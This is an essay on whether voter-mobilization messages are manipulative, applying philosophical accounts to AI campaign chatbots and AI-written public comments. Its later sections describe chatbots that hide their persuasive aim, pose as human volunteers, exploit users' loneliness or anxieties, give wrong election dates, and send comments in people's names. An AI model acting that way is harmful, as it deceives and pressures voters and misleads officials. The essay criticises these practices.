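Choosing whom to encourage can be unfair even if every message is honest. A message can also wrong the person who receives it, regardless of who else receives one. People usually call this manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what the word covers, and some messages that campaigns actually send are manipulative under one definition but not under another.

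When used as a criticism, "manipulation" means influence that wrongs a person by the way it affects their choice. It differs from persuasion by reasons and from coercion, which is easier to define. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion as leaving people only one acceptable option. Some theorists prefer a neutral definition of manipulation and decide afterwards whether a given case was wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), points out that a doctor might manipulate a patient to improve the patient's health.

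Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a common view that there is a presumption against manipulation, which other considerations can defeat or outweigh. For example, an interrogator may be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one version of this view, an honest method would still be better if there were one.

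### Influence that leaves judgment out

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. His clearest case is subliminal advertising, which is supposed to change what people buy by showing them a message too briefly to notice. Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work nearly that well, but if it did, viewers couldn't consider the message because they wouldn't know they had seen one.

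Sunstein included the word "sufficiently" because without it his definition would cover a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice, or a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by describing the lives of real couples. But the word also makes the definition vague about political advertising. Sunstein mentions Lyndon Johnson's 1964 television ad, which showed a mushroom cloud and ended, "The stakes are too high for you to stay home." The ad used fear to urge people to vote, but nuclear war was a real issue in the election, and viewers had weeks to think about it. Sunstein's definition doesn't specify how much reflection would have been enough.

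Some influences seem innocent even though they involve little reflection. Graphic pictures of what can happen to people who text while driving may tell drivers nothing new, but few people would call the pictures manipulative.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different test in 1996. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and people should give most attention to what matters most for the decision. Manipulating someone, in his view, means trying to make their state of mind fall short of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unjustified jealousy.

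Supporters of this approach disagree about whose standards count. Suppose a volunteer sincerely but wrongly tells voters that a race is extremely close. In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulation depends on what the influencer believes, so she has not manipulated anyone. In a version where it depends on whether the resulting belief is faulty, she may have. The difference matters for campaigns because they often give volunteers scripts that the volunteers can't check.

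Noggle's test also seems to miss nagging. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may not give his parents any false belief or unsuitable emotion. They may give in because they are tired of hearing about it.

### Pressure short of coercion

Nagging is easier to explain if manipulation can be a kind of pressure. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor has made refusal uncomfortable without persuading or forcing the patient.

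The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure think pressure is only one form of it. Defining manipulation solely as pressure would leave out Iago, who relies on deceit. The definition may also include too much. Customers who openly tell a shop that they will go elsewhere unless it raises its workers' wages are applying pressure, but it would be odd to call that manipulation.

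Joel Rudinow suggested a narrower definition in 1978, under which pressure is manipulative only if it is aimed at a weakness that the manipulator thinks will make it hard for the target to resist. The shop can calculate whether higher wages would cost more than the lost customers, whereas the doctor is taking advantage of a patient's reluctance to displease him.

Noggle has since tried to bring trickery and pressure under a single definition. In work published in 2025, he argues that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. In his account, trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure leads people to act against their own better judgment. It is not clear that all manipulative pressure works this way, since someone who gives in to emotional blackmail may have sensibly decided that keeping the peace is worth it.

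### Hidden influence

For Susser and colleagues, manipulation is always a hidden influence, one that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They argue that once a person knows someone is trying to influence her, she can take that into account when deciding, so the decision remains her own. If she doesn't know, she may act on somebody else's plan while thinking it is hers.

Susser and colleagues' clearest example comes from a Facebook strategy document leaked in 2017. It reportedly described how the company could identify moments when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure," which advertisers could then use. Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state. Few teenagers targeted this way would have known why a particular ad appeared when it did. The example combines three features that Susser and colleagues associate with manipulation: the influence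 is hidden, it exploits a weakness, and it targets particular people. They consider only the first necessary, but more precise targeting makes a practice more worrying.

Sunstein has objected that it is hard to say exactly what must be disclosed. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packs doesn't usually explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues reply that people don't need to know the full psychology, as long as their ordinary assumptions about an influence are correct. Smokers can guess that health officials want to scare them into quitting. If they discovered that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures to get people to drink instead of smoke, they would rightly feel manipulated. By the same reasoning, a party that sends reminders under a nonpartisan name is hiding something important.

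Influence seems able to be manipulative even when it is open. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father doesn't want his adult daughter to visit New York, so he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear." She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. This looks like manipulation even if she knows exactly what he is doing. Klenk also cites Moti Gorin's story of an office worker who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that he can beat her to a promotion.

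Susser and colleagues deny that these are cases of manipulation. They say the influence was coercion if the target couldn't resist it, and persuasion by bad reasons if she could but didn't. This is hard to accept about the office worker, since it puts his behavior in the same category as a poor argument even though he chose his method because of his colleague's addiction.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, an influence stops being manipulative as soon as the target notices it, so whether a salesman manipulates a customer depends partly on how alert the customer is. Governments might then conclude that they should teach the public to be more suspicious and leave the manipulators alone. Susser and colleagues can answer part of this because they recommend judging a practice by the effect a reasonable person would expect it to have, whether or not it succeeds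 each time. But they would still have to say that the father never manipulated his daughter.

### Influence that ignores reasons

Klenk proposes that a person acts manipulatively if they want someone to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. They would have chosen the same method even if it showed none. Gorin similarly sees manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Klenk's definition is broader because it requires only indifference.

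Influence can be manipulative even when the person being influenced understands how it works. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing, who starts seeing ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had not planned to have children, and she knows exactly how and why the ads reached her, but she begins to doubt her decision anyway. On Klenk's account, the ads are manipulative because the advertisers wanted sales and didn't care whether the ads gave her a good reason to want a child.

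The definition also helps with software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program that tries different notifications and keeps those that most increase a behavior, such as voting for a particular candidate. The program could end up using a trick that no person designed. Susser and colleagues require that someone intended to hide the influence, so it is unclear whether their definition applies. On Klenk's approach, the program's designers could be responsible because they took too little care over how it would influence people.

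But indifference to reasons is common and often harmless. Someone who organizes a street party next to a polling place may care only about how many people come and vote. That is probably manipulation by Klenk's definition. He accepts that manipulation is often permissible, for example when parents deal with young children. His definition therefore has to be combined with some other principle to determine what a campaign should not do.

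### A promise to tell the neighbors

Suppose a group sends an idealized version of Michigan's Neighbors letter, which shows who on the street voted last time, before a local election. The information is accurate, the group signs its name, and it intends to keep its promise to send everyone an updated list. Most people would probably say something is wrong with the letter, but whether it is manipulative depends on which of the five accounts one accepts.

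**Hidden influence.** The letter is not manipulative, because the group says what it wants and what it will do. It would be manipulative if the group did not intend to send the updated list. Susser and colleagues say a manager manipulates her staff if she threatens to fire them without the authority to do so, because the staff misunderstand their options. A bluff about telling the neighbors would mislead voters in the same way.

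Sunstein's definition, which is based on insufficient reflection, doesn't firmly settle whether the letter is manipulative. Fear of embarrassment is often quick and automatic, and the group is relying on it. But the recipient has days to think, and even if she resents the letter, she could calmly decide that avoiding an awkward conversation is worth a trip to the polls.

**Faulty states of mind.** The letter gives her no false belief, so it is manipulative only if it makes her feel more shame than the situation deserves, or pay too much attention to her reputation and too little to the election. Whether the shame is excessive depends on whether staying home is shameful. The encyclopedia suggests that it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about wanting to do something seriously immoral. If citizens have no duty to vote, the shame is much harder to defend.

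The letter clearly counts as manipulation on the pressure account, because the group has attached a social penalty to staying home that has nothing to do with who would govern well. The pressure falls well short of coercion, since about 62% of the people who received the letter in Michigan did not vote. Rudinow's narrower definition would probably include the letter too, if a strong concern about what the neighbors think counts as a weakness.

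**Indifference to reasons.** On Klenk's account, whether the letter is manipulative depends on why the group chose it. The letter is manipulative if the group picked it because it produced the most votes and would have sent it whatever it said. It does give the recipient one reason to vote, since her neighbors will find out whether she did, but the group created that reason itself. If another group sent the same letter because it sincerely believed that neighbors owe each other an account of their civic behavior, Klenk might have to say that its letter is not manipulative.

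The pressure account comes closest to what recipients complain about, since they rarely say that the letter fooled them. But the letter may also wrong them in a way unrelated to its effect on their choice. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates some independent right. One candidate here is the recipient's interest in not having strangers send her voting history to her neighbors. American voting records are public, so she probably has no legal right to keep hers secret, but mailing a record to her neighbors is different from leaving it where anyone can look it up. This would explain why the letter seems worse than one that shows her only her own household's record.

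No single definition fits all these cases well. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, which covers most examples but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it can be more useful to identify the particular feature that bothers people and ask whether it is wrong. For a message to voters, this means checking separately whether it misleads people, hides its purpose or sender, or adds a penalty unrelated to the election.

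### Do nudges undermine a voter's autonomy?

Many techniques for raising turnout are nudges, changes in how a choice is presented that shift behavior without removing options or making any of them much more expensive or difficult. Critics worry that some nudges work by exploiting habits and biases people don't notice. Someone who votes because a message mentioned two things in a particular order can't easily say that the decision was fully her own, even if she is happy with it.

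Some influence is unavoidable, as defenders often point out. A surgeon describing an operation has to give either its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, or put one of the figures first. But this doesn't excuse every deliberate choice of wording. The encyclopedia compares it to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. A man still does wrong if he uses the crowd as cover to push a rival for a job out the door.

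Neil Levy gives a better answer in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), where he argues that many nudges give people reasons. If an employer enrolls its workers in a pension plan by default, it is implicitly recommending the plan, and a worker who stays enrolled may be sensibly taking that advice. Her choice can count as a response to evidence even if she doesn't consciously think it through. Sunstein likewise says that a default can carry information about what the people who set it think is best, but adds that defaults also work through inertia.

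The same argument applies to a message saying that most people in a town vote. What other people do is evidence about what is normal and worthwhile, so responding to it isn't necessarily irrational. Sunstein thinks an official can choose the most effective of several such messages without manipulating anyone, as long as it is true. Susser and colleagues, however, consider it plausibly manipulative that Minnesota encouraged residents to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% already did, because the purpose of the message may have been hidden.

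Sunstein's argument is stronger here, since a taxpayer who receives such a message from the state can easily guess its purpose. But Levy's defense works only if the signal isn't misleading. If a campaign searches through dozens of true statistics for one that makes voting look more common than it is, it gives recipients misleading evidence. The political theorist Keith Dowding offers a useful check, which is that persuaders in a democracy should not appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves. If a campaign manager would not be moved by the statistic if she knew how her staff had chosen it, she should not send it.

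Plain reminders are much less controversial. Sunstein says that in ordinary circumstances it isn't plausible to call a reminder manipulative. A reminder openly gives people a fact they can use and leaves the decision to them.

### Reminders and the choice to abstain

Another defense of reminders to vote is that they can serve the voter's own aim. If someone wants to vote but might lose track of the date, a reminder helps her do what she has already decided to do, without telling her whom to support. On this view, mobilization is easier to justify than an attempt to change people's opinions, where the sender often wants something the recipient doesn't.

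But this argument justifies only as much influence as the voter would accept. A person can agree to manipulation. Sunstein gives the example of an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique that might stop him from drinking. Few people have asked a campaign for anything like that. Someone who wants to remember the election has good reason to welcome a text with the date, but not a letter to her neighbors.

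The argument also fails for a person who has chosen to abstain. She may dislike all the candidates, object to voting on religious grounds, or think she knows too little about the race. One reminder does her no harm, and she can ignore it. If the messages continue after she has said no, or become more emotional, the sender is trying to change her plans and can no longer claim to be helping her carry them out. The campaign also can't assume that she has made a mistake. Sunstein's case against manipulation relies partly on John Stuart Mill's view that people usually know their own interests and circumstances better than outsiders do. A voter file shows that someone didn't vote in 2022, but not whether she forgot, was ill or decided against it.

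Massimo Renzo argues that manipulating people for their own good still imposes an end on them, because the manipulator does not treat them as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. A nonpartisan group that frightens people into voting may sincerely want them to have more influence, but it still takes away their decision about whether to vote.

### Is there a duty to vote?

If people have a duty to vote, abstaining may not be a purely personal choice. Julia Maskivker defends such a duty in *The Duty to Vote* (2019), comparing it to the duty to help a stranger in serious need when helping requires little sacrifice. Bad governments cause great suffering, citizens can help prevent it by electing better ones, and voting usually takes little time. One vote will almost never decide the result, but Maskivker thinks people can still have a duty to do their part in a shared effort. The duty is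 to vote with care, which includes learning enough to judge which candidates would govern justly.

Jason Brennan disagrees in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011). He argues that people have no general duty to vote, because they can contribute to society in many other ways, such as by working or volunteering. But anyone who does vote should have good grounds for thinking that their choice will serve the common good, and people who would vote out of ignorance or prejudice should stay home. Brennan compares bad voting to pollution. One person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, but people shouldn't take part in something collectively harmful when they can easily avoid it, and not voting is easy. He isn't saying that the government should take away their right to vote, since people can have a right to do something that they ought not to do.

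Maskivker considers mobilization valuable because a reminder helps people do what they owe to others, but a campaign that brings people to the polls should also help them understand the ballot. Brennan's view gives campaigns a reason to inform people before encouraging them to vote, and perhaps not to encourage some people at all. His concern about uninformed voting applies to many of the people turnout drives try to reach, since those still not planning to vote in a prominent election tend to know less about politics.

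That doesn't prove these people would vote badly. A tenant who can't name her senator may know well how a housing policy has affected her. Many regular voters are also poorly informed, and few people ask them to stay home. If mobilizers contacted only people who did well on a political quiz, they would probably add to the advantage that educated and wealthy citizens already have. Brennan's argument is a better guide for an individual deciding whether to vote than for a campaign deciding whom to remind.

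The two philosophers agree that nobody has a duty to cast a careless vote, so neither view gives much support to methods that only raise turnout. Measured by turnout, the Neighbors letter would be just as successful if every extra voter picked candidates at random.

Even if Maskivker is right, a duty to vote would not justify every way of enforcing it. People have a duty to keep their promises, but a stranger isn't entitled to publish a list of those who break them. The encyclopedia's suggestion about guilt also applied to seriously immoral choices, and missing a quiet local primary isn't one. A duty to vote would make it fair to tell people that they ought to vote and why, but exposing nonvoters to their neighbors would need a further argument.

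### Wrongs to the voter and wrongs to the public

Manipulation wrongs the voter by interfering with her choice. It can also wrong the public, which is entitled to an election that reflects citizens' own judgment. Susser and colleagues make this second point, describing autonomy as both a personal and a political good. Democratic institutions are supposed to respond to decisions citizens reached for themselves, so hidden influence on enough voters threatens collective self-government.

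Eric Beerbohm, who later wrote about campaigning in *The Ethics of Electioneering* (2016), argues in *In Our Name* (2012) that democratic citizens share responsibility for what their government does on their behalf. If they do, a campaign that manipulates a voter interferes with her choice and also leaves her partly answerable for the result. This suggests that campaigns have a stronger duty to be honest than ordinary advertisers, whose customers are not usually helping to decide how other people will live.

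Sunstein partly defends campaigns. Everyone knows that they want votes, so people expect some emotional music and flattering photography and can discount it. Governments have less freedom, because citizens don't expect their own officials to treat them as targets. He adds that campaigns can still go too far. His defense is weaker when people don't realize that a message comes from a campaign.

A campaign can wrong a voter without wronging the public. Suppose a false warning about a fine frightens one man into voting in a race that his candidate wins by 20 points. The lie doesn't change the result, and he votes for the candidate he prefers, but the campaign still controls what he does by lying to him. The Neighbors letter pressures recipients to vote but leaves them free to choose their candidates, and it may make the electorate more representative. If it does, the public benefits from a method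 that wrongs individual voters. That benefit counts for something, but a group that could get much of it from a gentler letter has little excuse for using the harsher one.

An influence can also wrong the public without wronging any individual voter. The social network that Zittrain imagined, which reminds only one candidate's supporters to vote, doesn't trick or pressure any of them. Each person who votes acts on their own judgment, but the company has helped decide who votes. Gerrymandering, in which politicians draw district boundaries to favor their own side, is similar. The political scientist William Riker used the phrase "structuring the world so you can win" for such tactics, which can change who holds power without changing what any voter thinks.

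A small effect limits the damage to the election, but the sender of a deceptive text has still tried to deceive everyone who received it. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to succeed, so they would say the sender manipulated only the recipients whose decisions the text affected. They would still call sending such texts a manipulative practice.

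## Which AI mobilization techniques respect the voter?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but each of their accounts gives a campaign something to check before it sends a message. Together they suggest five tests.

| Test | What to check | Account that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is the content true, and does it leave a true impression? | Noggle's view that manipulation produces faulty states of mind |
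| Sender | Does the recipient know who is behind the message and what they want? | Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation is hidden influence |
| Disclosure | Would the method still work if the sender explained it? | Hidden influence, and Sunstein's concern that people get a chance to reflect |
| Refusal | Can the recipient say no, or say nothing, without a penalty? | The view that manipulation is pressure |
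| Aim | Does the message help the person do something they already want to do? | Renzo's objection to imposing ends on people and, more loosely, Klenk's concern with indifference to reasons |

A message fails the aim test if it doesn't serve an aim the voter already has. Failing only means that the sender can't claim to be helping the voter, and the message can still be legitimate. For example, a volunteer can legitimately give a committed abstainer a good argument for voting, because she is treating him as someone who can weigh reasons.

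Some of the tests conflict. The Neighbors letter easily passes the disclosure test, since it works only if recipients understand what the sender will do, but it fails the refusal test. The sender and refusal tests also conflict, because a stranger is easier to ignore than a friend.

Telling voters the truth can also conflict with helping them do what they want. Suppose a woman who is always late wants to vote, and her friend tells her that the polls close at seven when they close at eight. The lie helps her vote, and she might laugh about it afterwards. But a campaign that sent the same lie to a million people would turn away those who could only get there between seven and eight.

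Telling a person falsehoods or penalizing them for refusing wrongs them in itself, so doing well on the other tests can't make up for it unless the person has agreed to be treated that way. Failing the disclosure test is a strong warning sign, but its seriousness depends on what the sender is hiding.

### Reminders, plans and identity

A text with the date and the correct polling place passes every test if the recipient wants to vote. The sender doesn't know whether she does, but one text does no harm to someone who doesn't. If a recipient asks for the texts to stop, a sender using a chatbot has less excuse for continuing than one using an older system, because the chatbot can understand "please leave me alone" in addition to the standard keyword.

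Helping someone make a voting plan also respects them, provided the chatbot first asks whether they intend to vote. A campaign can explain this method openly, because most people know they sometimes fail to do what they intend.

The best objection to voting plans is that they can reveal private details, such as when someone finishes work, who looks after her children and when her house is empty. NPR reported that campaign chatbots collect information about what voters want and use it to shape later messages. A campaign should delete the details of a plan after the election, or tell people beforehand what it will keep.

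Appeals to identity are harder to judge. The "be a voter" wording hardly matters because it probably has little effect. But the identity strategy in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition study went further. The AI was supposed to build up participants' image of themselves as people who turn values into action, so that signing would fit that image. A chatbot has little basis for telling someone this after a few minutes of typing, and if it tells everybody the same thing, it is presenting flattery as an observation. It is fair, though, to remind a woman that she has voted in every school board election since her son started kindergarten if she mentioned it herself.

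Defenders could reply that a description can also invite someone to live up to it. Parents call a child helpful partly to make the child helpful, and nobody minds. That is a good point, but a chatbot can invite a person openly by asking whether she wants to be someone who votes.

### Regret and small commitments

Asking a voter whether she would regret staying home can help her decide, and the question is acceptable if she is free to answer no. It is different if the chatbot has her imagine waking up to find that her candidate lost by one vote, because this draws far too much attention to something that almost never happens outside very small elections.

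There is reason to hold a campaign's chatbot to a higher standard than a campaign speech, even when both dwell on the consequences of defeat. People who hear one side's speeches usually hear the other side's too, but a chatbot talking privately with a voter is unlikely to mention that she might also regret voting for someone she knew little about.

Stepwise commitment, in the form that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, does not respect the voter. The AI led people from shared values to stated intentions and then to an explicit pledge, so that signing seemed the only consistent thing to do. Many people would have stopped at the start if the AI had told them that its easy questions were meant to make the last one awkward to refuse. The AI also had instructions to hide its aim. The researchers debriefed participants afterwards, which a campaign has no reason to do.

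The technique has a serious defense. Someone who says that child poverty matters to her has a reason to sign a petition against it, and pointing this out is an ordinary argument. A chatbot can say at the start that it hopes she will sign, and then make that argument. It should also accept that she may have changed her mind. Facts alone produced most of the same gain, so a campaign would lose little by giving up the technique.

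### Bots that pose as people

A chatbot that calls itself Sarah and claims to be a volunteer fails both the truth and sender tests. People are often polite to volunteers because volunteers are giving up their evening, and may take that effort as a sign that the candidate has real support. In Chen and colleagues' study, claiming to be human made a chatbot no more persuasive, which gives a campaign even less excuse for lying.

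A chatbot that speaks as the candidate is harder to judge. Staff have long written letters for candidates to sign, and most readers know it. But a candidate can't approve each of a chatbot's answers before it goes out, as they can with a letter. An answer such as "I will fix that road" also sounds like a promise from the candidate. The practice is acceptable if the first message makes clear that an AI is speaking for the candidate, and if the candidate takes responsibility for what it says.

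Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that clients who use AI texting avoid publicity partly to protect their methods and partly because it is unclear how the public will react. Protecting a method from rivals is normal, but a campaign that hides its use of AI because voters might object has failed the disclosure test.

### Friends and neighbors

A chatbot could write "Four of your friends have already voted" without knowing whether any of them had. No campaign should send this message, because it lies about whether friends voted, the information that seems to have made Facebook's reminder work. If voting histories make the claim very likely to be true, the campaign should say that these friends usually vote, provided it can do so without exposing their records. Even Facebook's reminder relied on users who could click "I Voted" without voting, so "Four friends say they voted" would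 be more accurate.

Messages that cite neighbors' voting records are a harder case because everything in them may be true. A chatbot could turn Michigan's Neighbors letter into a personal conversation by writing, "Maria at number 14 voted in August and you didn't. What got in the way?" Campaigns should not do this, because it threatens the recipient with a social penalty for staying home and presses them to explain why they didn't vote.

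The strongest argument for the original letter is how well it worked. Rejecting it means that some people who would have voted won't. But the letter showing only the household's own record produced more than half the increase in turnout, and it doesn't use Maria as an example without her consent.

### Attachment and anxiety

Santalucia told NPR that some people talk to his firm's chatbot for hours. Users can form much closer ties with companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend or partner. If one tells a lonely man, "I'd be so disappointed in you if you didn't vote," he may feel that refusing would damage the relationship, like the patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting her doctor. The message also exploits his loneliness, and it is false if the software feels no disappointment. A companion chatbot may remind him of the election, but it should not make its affection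 seem to depend on whether he votes.

Friends put this sort of pressure on each other all the time, and few people would call it wrong. But a friend has a stake in both the election and the friendship, while a company can have its software use the same line on every user who has grown attached to it. The comparison is still a good argument for allowing the plain reminder, since a lonely person may have nobody else who would send one.

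Messages tuned to people's anxieties are the hardest case, because politics is supposed to deal with what people worry about. If a man tells a chatbot that he is afraid of losing his health coverage, and the election will affect it, the chatbot should tell him so. But suppose software infers from his late-night messages that he panics about money, and sends him a bleak text about the economy at two in the morning. Every word could be true, but he would be appalled to learn that the sender wanted to reach him when he was least able to think clearly.

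A workable rule is that campaigns may guess which issues matter to someone but may not use guesses about their emotional state. A good canvasser also guesses at issues, and one who sees a child's bicycle in the yard will guess that the family cares about schools. It may be impossible to say exactly where a concern becomes an anxiety. A campaign whose software selects messages by their results would also have to check that the software follows the rule.

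### When a sincere reminder is wrong

On Noggle's 1996 account, a volunteer who gives out the wrong date by mistake hasn't manipulated anyone. But a voter who relies on that date can still lose her vote. Accuracy therefore needs a standard closer to negligence, which depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it could do, and what the sender did to prevent it.

Chatbots have improved since 2024, when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that expert testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One model's answer was that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States.

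The more recent results vary a good deal:

- States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in September and October 2025, and none in January and February 2026. The later round covered three states instead of six, so the two are not perfectly comparable. Many answers were still incomplete. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.
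- de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June on questions about ten states. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time. DeepSeek's V4 Pro relied on information from past elections in 20% of its English answers.

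Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap between 0% and 12%. States United asked about basics such as registration and election dates, while de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They also reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards that ordinary users get. Their 12% is a better guide to how models perform when rules have just changed than to their average performance nationwide.

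The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and the share of outdated or inaccurate ones rose from 12% to 18%. One of the best arguments for AI mobilization is that it can help people in any language, but these results suggest that some of the people with the most to gain would get worse answers.

Chatbots also struggle with questions about a particular address. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analyzed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots had made for addresses across the country. 48% of the guides named no congressional district, and 22% of the rest (about 11% of all the guides) named the wrong one. A website whose owner called himself "just a guy with a laptop" was the source of one ChatGPT error.

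Small error rates matter because the benefits of mobilization are also small. Suppose an assistant answers questions from 100,000 people before a midterm, half of whom would vote anyway. If its answers raised turnout by 0.22 points, as much as the average cold text does, it would add 220 voters. But if 12% of its answers were misleading, 6,000 of the 50,000 people who would have voted anyway would get a misleading answer. If one in 27 of them lost their vote as a result, the gain would disappear.

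Some errors do less harm than others. If an AI gives a voter a date one day before the election, the voter wastes a trip but can still vote the next day. Muse Spark twice made the more harmful error, giving Election Day as November 4, 2026, when it was November 3. Anyone who waited until the 4th to vote would have been too late.

A mobilizer should take dates and places directly from official records and have the AI say when it can't find them. This is already possible for some questions. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its answers about polling places, but 33.6% of its answers to other questions.

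This may seem too strict, because people make mistakes too. None of these tests compared chatbots with volunteers, and in Ash and colleagues' experiment, people using a chatbot made fewer errors than people reading the official guide. An imperfect chatbot could leave voters better informed than they would be without it. That is a good reason to let chatbots explain a complicated ballot measure, but it doesn't excuse a wrong date that the sender could have looked up.

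### Petitions and public comments

AI that helps people write to the government can mislead both the citizen who sends the message and the official who reads it. Officials need to know whether a real person holds the view and chose to express it.

Suppose a tenant who speaks little English wants her city council to act on unsafe housing. She tells a chatbot what is wrong with her building, corrects its draft and sends it. The complaint and the decision to write are hers, so this is no more deceptive than getting help from a cousin. *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, notes that such tools may be especially valuable to people with disabilities.

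The analysis also describes Objector, a British service that scans planning applications for grounds to object, then writes letters and speeches. Its users do oppose the projects, but they may never have thought of the reasons in their letters, so officials could be answering arguments that nobody sincerely holds. Still, people with money could already hire a lawyer to find arguments. A letter can count as the user's own if she has read it and would defend it.

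It is worse if someone clicks a button and a letter she barely looked at goes out in her name. People who sign petitions don't write the text either, but officials know that and can interpret 20,000 signatures accordingly. If AI words each of 20,000 letters differently, officials may think that every sender cared enough to write one. A campaign that wants to show how many people endorse its text should send a petition.

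In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality in much of the Los Angeles area, received more than 20,000 comments whose origin is still disputed. It was considering rules to encourage a shift from gas heaters to electric ones, but its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the comments opposing the rules to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The consultant who hired CiviClick, Matt Klink, is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California's gas utility.

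According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, agency staff contacted 172 of the people named to check whether the comments were genuine, and got five replies. Two confirmed that they had sent letters, and three said they knew nothing about them. This is good evidence that some letters went out without the named person's knowledge, but five replies are too few to show how many. Even if the five had been a random sample, the share of such letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

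AI's role is less certain than the Government Technology headline suggests. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company did not use AI in this campaign, although it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. He had earlier said that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people. If every comment was genuine, about 4% of those people sent one. That is slightly below the 5–10% response rate that Vector Political estimates for political texts, so the number of comments alone doesn't show that they were fake.

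It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced it, and most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten. But Klink said that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board of a legal challenge.

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that at least 10 emails to Bay Area air regulators used people's names without their consent. That campaign used another platform, Speak4. The Sierra Club has an interest in discrediting the opposition because it supported the South Coast rules, but it was the San Francisco Chronicle that found the misused names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails backing a gas pipeline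 and learned that the named constituents had not sent them.

People submitted fake public comments on a huge scale before today's chatbots existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favoring some traffic. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced over 8.5 million of the fakes. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of them made up the responses. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting the rules under invented names.

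Using someone's name without permission is therefore wrong whether or not AI wrote the letter. But AI makes the fraud harder to detect. Analysts could spot many of the 2017 comments because they repeated the same phrases, while a language model can word each comment differently.

### Does it matter that one sender talks to millions?

A volunteer who asks twenty neighbors about their voting plans does nothing wrong. One company's software could have the same kind of conversation with ten million people and adapt to each of them.

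One answer is that if a conversation respects one person, it also respects everyone else it is repeated with. Manipulation wrongs a particular person, and each of the ten million gets the same treatment as one of the volunteer's neighbors. Objecting to scale could also deny help to people volunteers never reach. The small measured effects are somewhat reassuring, since Vote.org texted millions of people and raised turnout by only a fraction of a percentage point.

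The opposing view is that a volunteer's conversations are acceptable partly because volunteers have limits. A volunteer who misremembers the election date misleads a dozen people, while one error in a shared system can mislead everyone who uses it. A volunteer can also throw away a dishonest script or show it to a reporter. But a campaign can change its software's messages without having to win over thousands of volunteers.

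A campaign can also learn far more about voters through software than through volunteers. Santalucia told NPR that his firm is "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before." By comparing millions of conversations, a campaign could find out which phrases work on which sort of person. Voters have no comparable way to learn about the campaign. AI could also let a candidate with money but few supporters appear as popular as one who has persuaded 5,000 people to volunteer.

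For a reminder with the right polling place, the first answer is more convincing, because a million correct reminders are better than twenty. But appeals to identity and regret are tolerable from a volunteer partly because most volunteers aren't very good at them. If software has tested thousands of versions on millions of people, voters lose that protection, and a campaign should use these appeals only if it tells people what it is doing.

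Submitting public comments at scale can be deceptive even when each comment would be honest on its own, because officials treat the number of comments as evidence of what the public thinks. A California law signed in September 2026 adopts a version of this idea. It protects people's use of AI to deal with government agencies if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person" (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026).

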